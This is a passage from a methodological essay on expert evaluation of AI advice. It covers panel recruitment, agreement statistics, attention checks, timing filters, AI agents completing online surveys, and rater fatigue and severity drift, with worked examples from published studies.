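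Even an expert may be judging something outside their field. Android Authority reported in December 2024 that a Google contractor had changed its instructions to the people who rate answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Previously, raters could skip questions that needed specialist knowledge they lacked. The new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood. A dermatologist who has to judge advice about blood thinners faces a milder version of the same problem, and readers can't tell whether this happened if a paper describes its panel only as "physicians".

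### Asking colleagues

Other teams ask people they know instead of using platforms. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, sought clinicians to compare replies from a model and from human therapists in an online treatment for functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. They compiled a list of suitable institutions and clinicians, emailed them all, asked them to forward the invitation, and advertised on LinkedIn. Raters had to be practising psychologists or doctors with experience of either the disorder or online therapy.

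Of the 61 people who rated enough replies, the team removed five for failing attention checks, one for giving the same answer throughout and one for having neither kind of experience. Five of the remaining 54 said they were not currently seeing patients, which broke the eligibility rule. The researchers kept them because they knew them to have relevant clinical experience. Such personal knowledge can be better evidence than an entry in a register, but outsiders cannot check it. The team sensibly repeated the analysis without the five, and the results barely changed.

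Raters drawn from a network have a lot in common. Fifty of the 54 raters came from Denmark or Sweden, and four had written the human replies, though the team discarded their ratings of pairs that included their own work. As with the Spring Health clinicians, shared habits may have raised their agreement. It is also unclear how expert the group felt. Twenty-four had never delivered therapy online, and 17 described themselves as "somewhat qualified" or worse to rate this kind of message.

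### Hiring as if for a job

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The items are work products such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, and hardly any are personal advice, but the test is one of the strictest expert evaluations of AI so far. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They had 14 years' experience on average. They also had to pass an interview, background check, training and quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

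All of this vetting applied to the task writers. For the grading, OpenAI used "additional occupational experts", and Patwardhan and colleagues do not say whether they passed the same checks. Each grader received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking in detail. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time a grader saw a task.

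OpenAI ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks, and three graders compared every result with the human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a year of full-time work. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, then measured agreement by how close two graders' scores were, so a tie and a win counted as half an agreement. They did not correct for chance. If the model won half the time with no ties, two graders choosing at random would agree on 50% of comparisons, and 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42.

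Chance agreement is higher still when one side nearly always wins. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, and two people picking at random at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons, again ignoring ties. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers say this is because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's, but part of it must be chance. They also argue that kappa and alpha are less suited to ordered scores like theirs, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle such scores.

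A further exercise helps show how settled the verdicts were. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to the human version. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

The blinding was also incomplete. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. The long sessions probably helped graders check calculations and instructions properly, but also gave them more time to notice such clues. GDPval had no comparison group of less qualified graders, so it cannot show whether the vetting changed the results.

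### When trained readers reach the opposite verdict

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained and general readers, though on fiction and literary non-fiction rather than advice. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, and the general readers were 516 college graduates from Prolific. Both groups saw pairs of short passages imitating a famous author, one written by a model and the other by one of the 28 writers. Readers chose the better-written passage in some pairs and the one closer to the author's style in others.

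In the first part of the study, the researchers gave three ordinary chatbots a prompt with instructions and sample passages. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of the author it was to imitate.

| Readers | Question | Chose AI, prompted models | Chose AI, fine-tuned model | Kappa, prompted | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
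| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The percentages for the prompted models are converted from odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they were. The trained readers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But they seem to have divided the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because one passage in each pair must win, this squares the ordinary odds. The probabilities they give for the fine-tuned model fit this reading. A 74% chance of choosing AI means odds of 2.85, which squared is 8.1, close to their odds ratio of 8.16. By the same arithmetic, the trained readers preferred human writing over the prompted models' writing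 by a little under three to one.

Trained and general readers still differed widely. On writing quality, a study with only trained readers would have found a clear preference for human writing over the prompted models' writing, while one with only general readers would have found a modest preference for the AI writing. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human writing, but general readers did so by a wider margin.

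Training is only one possible reason for the gap. The trained readers had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they were comparing their fellow writers with a machine. They were much better paid, at $75 or $100 for ten comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so they may have read more carefully. Some may also have recognised the AI passages. The higher a passage scored on an AI detector, the less the trained readers liked it, while the general readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Skill at spotting stale prose and prejudice against AI would each produce this pattern.

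The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, but each pair from the prompted models had 19 of them and only three trained readers. If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability for quality of about 0.68 for the three trained readers together and 0.62 for the 19 general readers. A large enough group of non-experts can therefore be nearly as reliable as a few experts and still give a different answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers matter more for the question of whether AI books will compete with human ones, because they are closer to the people who buy books.

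### Choosing the better answer and finding the mistakes

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared doctors at three levels of experience as evaluators. The doctors evaluated replies from a hospital's drug information centre in Hannover to 70 questions that medical staff had sent in 2023, alongside replies from ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model by the time of publication. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator had four, and the "expert", a clinical pharmacologist, had 23.

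The beginner, the advanced evaluator and the expert nearly always chose the human reply over ChatGPT's, doing so 69, 68 and 70 times out of 70. Krippendorff's alpha for these choices was 0.943. They agreed much less about whether a reply contained a factual error, with an alpha of 0.486. The beginner found errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's replies, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. For the human replies, the rates were 5.7%, 7.1% and 17.1%.

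ChatGPT's worst mistakes make it plausible, though not certain, that anyone with some medical training can pick the better answer but only an expert can find the mistakes. It described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A patient would have no reason to doubt either statement.

The numbers support this conclusion less well. Krichevsky and colleagues say that the error rates reflected the evaluators' expertise, but the doctor with four years' experience found fewer errors than the one with a single year. With only one person at each level, the differences could come from personality as easily as from experience. All three also co-wrote the paper. There was no independent list of real errors, so the expert may have caught mistakes that the others missed or may have been stricter. The evaluators' comments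 show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors, and a stricter evaluator could count more of these.

The high agreement on preference is also a special case. The three doctors correctly identified almost every ChatGPT reply as AI, so their preferences may have reflected who wrote each reply. The median quality score was 5 out of 5 for the human replies and 2 for ChatGPT's, a difference large enough to see without 23 years' experience. Doctors might well disagree more if they compared those human replies with a current model's.

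The coefficient also depends on how the team recorded the choices. The published counts reproduce 0.943 if the three choices in ChatGPT's favour fell on different questions and the team recorded each choice as "reply A" or "reply B", labels that the random order kept roughly balanced. If the team had recorded the same choices as "human" or "chatbot", alpha would have been about −0.01, another instance of the kappa paradox. The contrast between 0.943 and 0.486 is therefore weak evidence by itself. The underlying counts are more informative. The evaluators seem to have been unanimous on 67 of 70 preferences, while the expert found errors in 16 more ChatGPT replies than the advanced evaluator did.

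### Junior and senior professionals

Expertise also varies within a profession. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, but "physician" covers everyone from a new resident to the head of a department. Zheng, Li and colleagues built a similar test in Chinese and had two groups of physicians score the same answers. One group was mostly junior, with 80 residents and 10 attending physicians, and the other had 45 attending or more senior physicians. They marked each of 30 criteria as met or not met for each answer, which gave 82,500 decisions that the researchers could match between the groups.

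The junior group marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the senior group 54.3%, so seniority made little difference to overall strictness. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on individual decisions with macro-F1, which weights the "met" and "not met" labels equally. It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 for answers from different models, with a mean of 0.772. When the labels are this evenly balanced, macro-F1 is close to percentage agreement, so a rough conversion gives a kappa of 0.54.

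The 0.54 agreement between juniors and seniors shows that they judge differently only if two residents, or two senior physicians, agree with each other more closely than that. Zheng and colleagues do not make that comparison. Much of the disagreement was over answers that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital, and two equally senior doctors could easily disagree about those. Seniority could also make little difference in this task because, as with the VERA-MH rubric, much of the expertise may have gone into writing the criteria. A senior doctor's advantage might be greater without a checklist, when the problem is one nobody thought to list.

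In the online therapy study, raters' backgrounds also seemed to matter little. The 54 clinicians scored the model's replies at 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the human therapists' at 3.96. Lamm and colleagues checked whether the comparison varied with seven rater characteristics, including profession, seniority and experience of the disorder. They report few effects, none larger than one point. But one point is large here, because the overall differences between model and therapist were all below a quarter of a point. Many subgroups were also too small to reveal a moderate effect. The researchers single out only one pattern, a slight preference for the model among clinically inactive raters, and there were only five of those raters.

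The clinicians' comments were more revealing than their scores. Thirty of them wrote comments, often describing the model's replies as polished but generic. Some thought the replies were too sympathetic and did not challenge patients enough, which could encourage patients to keep avoiding things they fear. A patient might well enjoy such a reply. Lamm and colleagues point out that people with complaints may be more likely to comment, so the comments do not prove the scores wrong. But they suggest that a five-point scale can miss some of what experts notice.

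### Experts for errors, users for preferences?

One option is to have experts look for errors and ordinary users say what they prefer. Experts are most useful for finding errors, because a reader who thinks Actrapid is a painkiller cannot mark down an answer that makes the same mistake. A broad panel is useful because most people who ask for advice are not therapists or doctors. If a team wants to know which chatbot people will choose or whose advice they will find clear, a group that resembles the users is the right one to ask, and professionals may be a poor substitute.

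The evidence only partly supports this division. Expertise had its biggest effect in these studies on preference, in Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of readers. The evidence on errors comes from three doctors, and the one of middle seniority found the fewest. Where professionals of different seniority agreed, they were either applying a ready-made list or choosing between answers of very unequal quality. As models improve and good answers become closer in quality, preferences may depend more on who is asked.

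Misreported jobs could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all for *When AI Gives Advice*. If ordinary Prolific members would have ranked the replies the same way, a few misreported jobs would do no harm, but recruiting people in advice-giving jobs would have added little beyond a better description of the panel. If real therapists and coaches would have ranked the replies differently, the result depends on how many of the 161 had the jobs they claimed. Having Prolific members with no advice-giving experience rate the same replies would have helped show which is true, and would have cost a few hundred dollars.

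## Attention checks and timing filters

A qualified therapist can still click through a rating task without reading it. Careless ratings can hide a real difference between two sources of advice or produce a false one. To detect careless rating, researchers include questions with known answers, time the work, look for suspicious patterns of scores and ask raters to explain their choices.

### How careless ratings change a result

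Suppose careful raters would give a chatbot's replies an average of 6 out of 7 and a forum's replies an average of 5. If a fifth of the panel clicks at random, those raters' scores average 4 for both sources, and the panel's averages fall to 5.6 and 4.8. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8. In general, when a proportion c of the ratings is random,

observed gap = (1 − c) × true gap

A rater who gives every reply a 6 shrinks the gap by the same amount. In pairwise choices, if a fifth of the votes were cast at random, a 70% preference would become 66%. Random clicking also adds scatter, which lowers reliability coefficients and makes real differences harder to detect.

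Raters who judge by length or layout can do more damage. Suppose careful readers would split evenly between AI and human replies, but a fifth of the panel always picks the longer one. If the AI's reply is longer in 90% of pairs, the panel will choose the AI 58% of the time, and the eight points above an even split will come entirely from raters who did not read the replies. These raters can also raise inter-rater reliability, because they can easily agree on which reply is longer.

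Style can also sway people who do read the advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 American adults from Prolific rate financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same. All 285 participants had passed attention checks and met a minimum time. When the source was not named on screen, they rated the planner's style better than the AI's on eight of ten measures, including the risk of financial harm. Some of this preference may be reasonable because the styles set out the reasoning differently, but attentive raters still judged the same advice partly by its style.

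### Questions with a known answer

An instructed question tells people exactly what to answer, which catches those who respond without reading. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a psychology study, asked 509 online participants to type a highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capitals. The researchers excluded the 69 (14%) who typed something else or nothing, though some of them may have read the instruction and mistyped the capitals. The researchers also asked participants whether their data should count, and nobody said no, so asking people to admit carelessness is a weak filter.

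Professionals fail attention checks as well. In the online therapy study, five of the 61 people (8%) who rated enough replies failed. The sample is too small and the checks too different to show whether clinicians are more attentive than other people.

An instructed question shows only that someone read the instruction. A catch item, a planted item with a known right answer, comes closer to the real task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5. Each person's set of 41 or 42 pairs included two pairs of identical answers. Over two rounds, the eight gave these pairs 48 ratings for overall similarity, meaning and form, of which 46 were 5s and two were 4s.

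This is good evidence that the group was looking at the texts, but two catch items are weak evidence about any one person. In the first round, a rater who read only half the pairs and guessed at random on the rest had about a 36% chance of giving both identical pairs a 5. A rater can also spot identical texts at a glance, so someone who skims for layout would pass.

People who passed the catch items still agreed little on the ordinary pairs, where Krippendorff's alpha for similarity of meaning was only 0.33. Qiu and colleagues also showed each person three pairs a second time, and no rating changed by more than a point. This suggests that inattention was not the main reason for the low agreement.

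Studies that show raters one reply at a time cannot use identical pairs, but they could plant a reply with a serious mistake, such as ChatGPT's description of an insulin brand as a painkiller. A rater who praised it would be either careless or unqualified. Every qualified rater has to be able to recognise the mistake, or the check will remove people who simply hold a different opinion.

### Giving the same score again and again

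Straight-lining rules target people who give the same answer to every question on a page. *Association Between mHealth Literacy and Hypertension-Related KAP Among Older Adults with Hypertension* excluded questionnaires with patterned answers on more than 80% of items, contradictory answers, or completion times under two minutes. Together, the three rules removed 173 of 1,673 questionnaires.

The same 80% rule could badly deplete an expert panel. It would have excluded both surgeons in the vascular study, who gave nearly every answer the top mark for agreement with guidelines because nearly every answer deserved it. It would also have excluded a psychiatrist in another study who gave 92% of items the same score and explained why.

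Repeated scores are more suspicious when the questions ask about unrelated things. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, an experiment on trust, therefore excluded people who answered "conceptually distinct items" in the same way. Opposed statements can also help identify careless raters, but not always. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a rater who marked 6 for every statement, including the one about pleasing over objective guidance, might not be careless, since the three co-authors in the follow-up also scored GPT-4o high for both effectiveness and pleasing.

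### Fifteen seconds a screen

Timing filters remove people who went too fast to have read the text. *When AI Gives Advice* preregistered a plan to exclude anyone who spent under 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens.

The 15-second cutoff was lenient given the length of the replies. GPT-4o's replies averaged 190.6 words for the 25 posts that the team reused in its second study, so a rater would have to read about 760 words a minute to finish one in 15 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable assumption for an adult silently reading ordinary English prose, the text alone takes about 48 seconds. The rater also had to give six ratings and write a suggestion on the same screen.

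The rule is even weaker because it removed only raters who rushed more than half of their eight screens, which means at least five. Someone could read all four replies to the first post, click through all four replies to the second, and stay in the study. If a fifth of the panel did this and rated the second set at random, a tenth of the ratings would be meaningless and the gaps between sources would shrink by a tenth. The median session of about 21 minutes suggests that the typical rater was not rushing, but it doesn't show how long the fastest few took.

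Other teams set limits that were at least as generous.

| Study | Minimum time | What the rater had to do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Gives Advice* | 15 seconds a screen, on at least four of eight screens | Read one reply, give six ratings, write a suggestion |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 30 seconds a comparison | Read two passages of up to 450 words, choose one, explain why in two or three sentences |
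| Kapadia and colleagues | Two minutes for the whole survey | Read four scenarios with advice, give 40 ratings |

A minimum of 30 seconds per comparison would mean reading the longest passages at 1,800 words a minute. A minimum of two minutes for 40 ratings allows three seconds per rating, which leaves no time to read the advice. Minimums this low remove only people who cannot have done the task.

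A team can also base the minimum time on how long other participants took. The experiment on mental health chatbots excluded anyone who finished in under 180 seconds, which was less than a third of the median time. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a third of the median would be seven minutes, whereas a rater could satisfy the 15-second rule by spending little more than a minute on the rating screens.

### Why not set stricter limits?

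Strict timing filters can remove people who are working properly, because raters often speed up for good reasons. OpenAI's GDPval graders worked faster on tasks they had seen before, presumably because they already knew the request and its files. An expert who knows which omission to look for may also need less time than a beginner. Among raters working in Setswana, a southern African language, speed did not predict agreement.

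A stricter time limit is especially risky when the text being rated affects which raters break it. Suppose half of a panel reads quickly and gives both human and AI replies a 5. The other half reads slowly and gives the human replies a 4 and the AI replies a 6. Across the whole panel, the human replies average 4.5 and the AI replies 5.5, a gap of 1.0. Because the human replies are shorter, the quick readers rate each one in 12 seconds but take 20 seconds for each AI reply.

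None of the raters in this example were careless, but if the team deletes every rating that took under 15 seconds, it loses the quick readers' ratings of the human replies and keeps their ratings of the AI replies. The average rating of the human replies drops to 4.0, the average for the AI replies stays at 5.5, and the gap grows to 1.5.

Deleting people instead of single ratings keeps the comparison balanced but can change the panel. If the team removes everyone who was ever too fast, only the slow readers remain and the gap becomes 2.0. That figure is correct for the slow readers, but not for the experts the team recruited. The rule in *When AI Gives Advice* removed all of a person's ratings, and each person had rated all four sources, so it could not remove ratings from one source alone. It could still have changed who was on the panel, since people who happened to get posts with short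 replies were more likely to fall under 15 seconds.

Excluding people who fail attention checks can also bias experiments that compare groups. Kapadia and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see a correct source label, a wrong one or none. If one kind of label had made people lose interest and fail more checks, the remaining participants would no longer have been comparable across groups. A check placed before any advice avoids this bias, though it cannot catch a rater whose attention fades later. Reporting the number of exclusions in each group would at least show whether there was a problem.

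Entry requirements also shape the panel before rating begins. *When AI Gives Advice* accepted only Prolific members with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more, while Chakrabarty and colleagues required a 100% approval rate from general readers. These rules probably keep out some careless people, but they also exclude experts who are new to the platform, such as a therapist who has just joined, and favour people who take a lot of online surveys.

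The best compromise is probably a lenient minimum reading time that depends on the length of the text. At 500 words a minute, the minimum would be 23 seconds for the average GPT-4o reply but under three seconds for the 22-word Reddit comment about becoming a fitness instructor. The team could add a few seconds for entering the ratings. It should choose the limit before seeing the data, then publish the results with and without the excluded raters. If the results differ, the filtered ones are not necessarily right.

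### Asking for reasons

Time limits miss people who leave the page open while doing something else. To catch them, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to justify every choice in two or three sentences that referred to the text. They flagged general readers for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic, off topic or inconsistent with the choice.

Written reasons are harder to fake than a click, but judging them leaves a lot to the researchers' discretion. A reader can have a real preference and explain it badly. If readers tend to praise bland prose in generic terms, removing people who give generic reasons would also remove votes for that prose. Still, the screening makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the general readers' low agreement about writing quality.

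Requiring written answers also tempts people to have a chatbot write them. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste at least once on a page with an open question, though some may have been using a translator or their own notes. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts the reported use of language models at close to a third in text-heavy online jobs. If a rater asks a chatbot which reply is better, the study records the chatbot's preference as an expert's.

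*When AI Gives Advice* disabled pasting and told raters not to use outside tools. The team also checked the raters' written suggestions with Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram classified nine of ten random samples of 40 suggestions as human-written overall and gave the tenth an overall score of 80.5% AI. The researchers think some suggestions in that sample may have been written with help from AI. But random samples from the same pool should be similar, so the outlier more likely means that Pangram's overall score is unstable.

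These suggestions served as a quality check, but GPT-5 also used them later to edit replies in the second study. If chatbots had written many of them, the "expert-guided" edits would partly have been guided by AI. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found in simulations that AI-written survey answers were more alike and more positive than human ones. Pangram's results make it unlikely that chatbots wrote the suggestions on a large scale.

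Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram more strictly, excluding anyone whose reasons it identified as AI-written. When they tested it on the literary passages in their study, it flagged none of the human passages and 97% of those from ordinary chatbots, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. Few raters would fine-tune a model just to explain their choices, so the 97% is more relevant. But the passages were up to 450 words long, and a reason of two or three sentences gives a detector much less text to analyze. A text detector also cannot show whether a chatbot chose the rating that goes with the text.

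### When no human is answering

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch people who were inattentive or confused. But in 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed both an attention check and tests meant to expose AI. In his abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he calls the threat to online surveys "potentially existential".

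Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think this goes too far. They argue that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, but not that it can keep up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members. They also distinguish such agents from real people who get help from a chatbot. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which gives them an interest in the answer. Their distinction is useful nonetheless, because a study with no fake raters can still have many raters who rely on AI.

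Estimates of how often AI agents take surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study of 13 survey companies. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake and had not let outsiders test its detector. The study's lead author said that the flagged responses were of low quality and probably came from simple scripts. When his team gave the survey to real chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. A filter that rewards consistent, attentive answers could therefore favour AI over people.

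Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, had no such tie to a single platform and first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so the team dropped those tests and kept five that few people failed. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between the in-person group and Prolific could be due to chance. All the commercial AI agents that worked from simple instructions failed. Some of the failures on the platforms may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text.

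Zhang and colleagues also showed that exclusions can change a result. They asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After they removed everyone who failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. But a real person who uses AI to complete surveys would probably fail the tests and also approve of the practice, so the drop does not prove that agents gave the excluded answers.

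Response times are also weak evidence of AI. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets because some timings were unusual. Chetverikov disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026). Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the timings could not show that bots had taken part, but they still thought such studies were at risk.

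Surveys of professionals can also attract fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through clinical networks, social media, professional bodies and consumer groups. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. Teams that recruit experts through an open link face the same risk, which they can greatly reduce by sending each known clinician a personal link.

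High pay may also make expert panels a more attractive target than ordinary surveys. One agent, whose designer knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, escaped detection, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1, so the researchers conclude that such an agent could not make money. That would not protect a study like Chakrabarty and colleagues', which paid its trained readers far more. Those readers came from known writing programmes, which is a better safeguard than any attention check, although it would not stop a real expert from asking a chatbot what to answer.

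## Whether rating many items in a session degrades expert judgement

Attention checks mostly catch people who never read carefully. They may miss an expert who reads the first reply closely but judges the eightieth by a different standard. This drift matters most for small trained panels, because each member rates far more items.

### Four effects of a long session

Fatigue makes a rater less careful, which can mean more random mistakes or more reliance on a habitual score, such as a 4 for anything that looks reasonable. Drift in strictness is a gradual change in the rater's standard, as when a reply worth a 3 in the first hour gets a 4 in the third. Carry-over is the influence of recent items on the current one. A rater may pull a score towards the scores just given (assimilation) or away from them (contrast), as when an average reply looks good after three bad ones. Learning is improvement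 from practice with the scale and from seeing how good the replies tend to be.

| Effect | Average score | Spread of scores | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | May stay the same, or move towards each rater's habitual score | Random mistakes widen it, habitual scores narrow it | Usually falls |
| Drift in strictness | Rises or falls gradually | Equally good items get different scores early and late | Falls if raters drift differently, may not change if they drift together |
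| Carry-over | Changes little if the order is random | Neighbouring scores become more alike or less alike | Falls if raters see different orders, can rise if they share one |
| Learning | May move as raters discover the range | Random mistakes become rarer | Rises |

The average score is a poor guide to fatigue because it can stay the same while reliability falls. Suppose the variance is 1.0 for items, 0.2 for raters' leniency and 0.8 for residual error, so that ICC(2,1) is 0.50. If tiredness doubles the residual variance, the ICC falls to 1.0 / 2.8, or 0.36. If tired raters' scores instead reflect only half of each difference between replies, the item variance falls to a quarter and the ICC to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20.

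Agreement between raters can also mislead when they all read the items in the same order, because each reply then comes at the same point in the session and follows the same replies for everyone. If the raters' standards drift in the same way, or earlier replies influence them in the same way, their scores shift together and agreement stays high despite the distortion. Giving each rater a different random order turns much of this distortion into disagreement between raters, which averaging their scores then reduces.

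### Shorter sessions for raters of spoken English

The best evidence that long sessions impair raters' judgement comes from language testing. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared four shift patterns that differed in daily scoring time and in how long raters worked without stopping. The 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks from TOEFL, a test of English. Of these answers, 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

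On average, raters with shorter shifts or sessions were more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked a six-hour shift in three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, so the longer shifts and sessions can't have made the scores badly inaccurate.

The experiment had only 72 raters across four patterns, an average of 18 per pattern, so a few unusually good raters could raise a whole group's results. The raters also applied a standard scale to short spoken answers, which is probably easier to sustain than judging long conversations about suicide.

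The best group rated for two hours at a time, so concern about fatigue is a weak reason to limit each person to two posts, as *When AI Gives Advice* did. Rating six posts would have taken about an hour.

Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, report a much larger effect. Four experienced Iranian teachers of English each scored and commented on 28 student essays, working for about three hours without a break. The average score rose from 4.7 out of 9 for the first four essays to 7.0 for the last four, while comments per essay fell from 21.6 to 14.3. All four raters said they had been tired, and three said tiredness had made them more lenient.

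Two of the raters read the essays in the opposite order from the other two, which should have separated the effect of position from the quality of the essays. But the paper describes the first group as essays "number 1 to 4", so it is unclear whether the averages follow each rater's own order or the essays' numbers. If they follow the numbers, the opposite orders cancel out any steady effect of fatigue, and the rise in scores must come mostly from the essays. Even if they follow each rater's order, the scores did not rise steadily, because the average fell from 6.7 in the fifth group of four essays to 5.7 in the sixth. The significance tests also treat the 112 scores as independent, although they came from only four people. No essay had a known correct score, so the raters may have started too harsh or finished too lenient.

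In a much larger group, raters became neither more nor less accurate overall as the days passed, although individuals varied. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 scores from 1,329 people who marked American school English tests. Experts had already scored these answers, and the system mixed them in with ordinary work so that raters would not notice. The average error was 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

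Evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters, by 0.012 points, even though their shift was shorter (3.75 hours, compared with 6.5). Many evening raters may have come from another job, so time spent rating is only part of what makes a person tired. Palermo counted days since each rater started, so this measure cannot show a decline within a day. Supervisors also monitored the raters and gave them feedback, so the result may not apply to experts who work alone at home.

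### Changes in strictness

The largest body of data on experts who repeat the same kind of judgement comes from breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. As readers worked through up to 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not change. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

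These readers became more accurate overall. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers raised their threshold for calling a woman back, then partly returned to the lower one after a break. They probably did not get better at seeing cancer. Easier cases at the end of a session cannot explain the pattern, because for some of the women, the two readers worked through the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on.

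A higher threshold can cause readers to miss cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers detected also fell by 5%. Readers who start by calling back many healthy women can become more reluctant with little harm, while those who already call back few healthy women will miss some cancers if they do the same.

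A therapist checking AI advice might likewise flag fewer replies as dangerous later in a session. If so, a panel that judged one chatbot in the morning and another in the afternoon would make the second look safer. Short sessions do not avoid the problem, because nearly half of the fall in the mammogram call-back rate came within the first 40 women. If raters of advice change in the same way, people who see only eight replies give all their scores while their standards are still changing quickly. A few practice items would probably help them more than a shorter session.

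Researchers in educational testing have statistical models for this kind of drift. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, treats each score as a result of both the quality of the work and the severity of the rater. For rater r at time t, the log odds of giving work j a score of k instead of k − 1 are

log odds = 1.7 × (θ_j − β_rt − d_rk)

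Here θ_j is the quality of the work, β_rt is the rater's severity at that time, and d_rk is how reluctant the rater is to move up to score k. If severity rises by 0.2, the odds of the higher score fall by 29%.

Earlier models estimated a rater's severity separately for each hour or day. Uto's model links the estimates:

β_rt ~ Normal(β_r,t−1, σ_r)

Each period's severity estimate starts from the previous one, and σ_r measures how much that rater's severity tends to change between periods. Linking the periods makes the estimates more precise because severity usually changes gradually and a single period may contain few scores.

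The model still needs a suitable study design. If all raters read the same replies in the same order and become more lenient as they go, the later replies will look better. No analysis of those scores alone could show whether the raters had become more lenient or the later replies were better.

### Carry-over from recent items

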